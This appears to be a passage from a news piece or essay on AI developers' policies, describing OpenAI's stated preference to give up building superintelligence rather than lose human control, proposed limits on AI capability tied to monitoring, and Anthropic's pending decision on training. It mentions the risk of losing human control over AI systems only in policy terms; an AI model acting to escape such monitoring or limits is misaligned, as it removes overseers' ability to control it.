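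OpenAI takes a position between the two. It says it would rather give up building a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, than risk losing human control. It proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may be, and would raise them as safety improved. The first condition for going further would be that people can monitor what the system does. Such limits need no warning to work, but they are a safeguard only if somebody other than the developer can enforce them. For now, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safety work has gone far enough to begin training.
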